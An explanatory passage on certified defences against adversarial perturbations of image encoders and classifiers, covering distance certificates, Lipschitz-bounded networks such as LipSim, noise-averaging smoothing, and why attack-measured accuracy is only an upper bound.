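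Kumar and Goldstein also certified distances between inner representations, using LPIPS, but for the output of an image generator. The attacker alters the 128 numbers that the generator starts from, not a photograph. Squared distances like those in LPIPS obey the triangle inequality only up to a factor of 2, which raises the bound from 3R to 10R. The proof would also hold for an encoder such as CLIP's, with Euclidean distance between embeddings. Certifying one input took one to three minutes on a gaming graphics card, with networks much smaller than a modern encoder.

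### Networks that can't stretch distances

Another kind of certificate comes from the network's design. A function has Lipschitz constant L if its output never moves more than L times as far as its input. ReLU has a constant of 1. A layer of weighted sums has a constant equal to the largest factor by which it can stretch an input, and dividing its weights by that factor brings the constant down to 1. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, so a network built entirely from such layers has a constant of at most 1. Ghazanfari and others (2023) used a network of this kind in *LipSim*, a perceptual metric with certificates for changes measured by Euclidean distance.

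At δ = 10, the attacker can move the representation by at most 15.4, so the bound on the distance ratio guarantees a ratio of 0.5 only if the source and guide are at least 31 apart in that layer. Two photographs that differ by 80 levels per colour value are about 123 apart as pixels, so the encoder would have to preserve a quarter of that distance. Useful encoders discard most pixel differences, because two quite different photographs of the same dog should get similar representations.

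Kumar and Goldstein mention an older method that gives an existing network a Lipschitz constant by averaging its outputs over noisy copies of the input. For embeddings of length 1, the constant is at most 0.8/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Proving that a change of size 15.4 moves the averaged embedding by less than 1 would require a σ of about 12, which is twelve times the difference between black and white and would make any picture unrecognisable.

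### Surviving attacks and having a proof

Accuracy measured under an attack is an upper limit on accuracy against the best possible attack. If AutoAttack leaves a classifier with 60% accuracy, a better attack could lower that figure. Running the attack for longer removed nearly all of logit pairing's reported accuracy. A new attack that used the network's inner layers and many more steps lowered the accuracy of adversarial weight perturbation by only a tenth of a percentage point, so that figure deserves much more trust, though it is still not certain.

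A certificate gives a lower limit on the size of the changes a network can resist. It covers every attack within the certified radius, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. The network may also resist much larger changes, but the certificate doesn't guarantee this. The certificate applies to the smoothed or redesigned network, not to the original, and it limits how far the output moves without ensuring that the output is useful.
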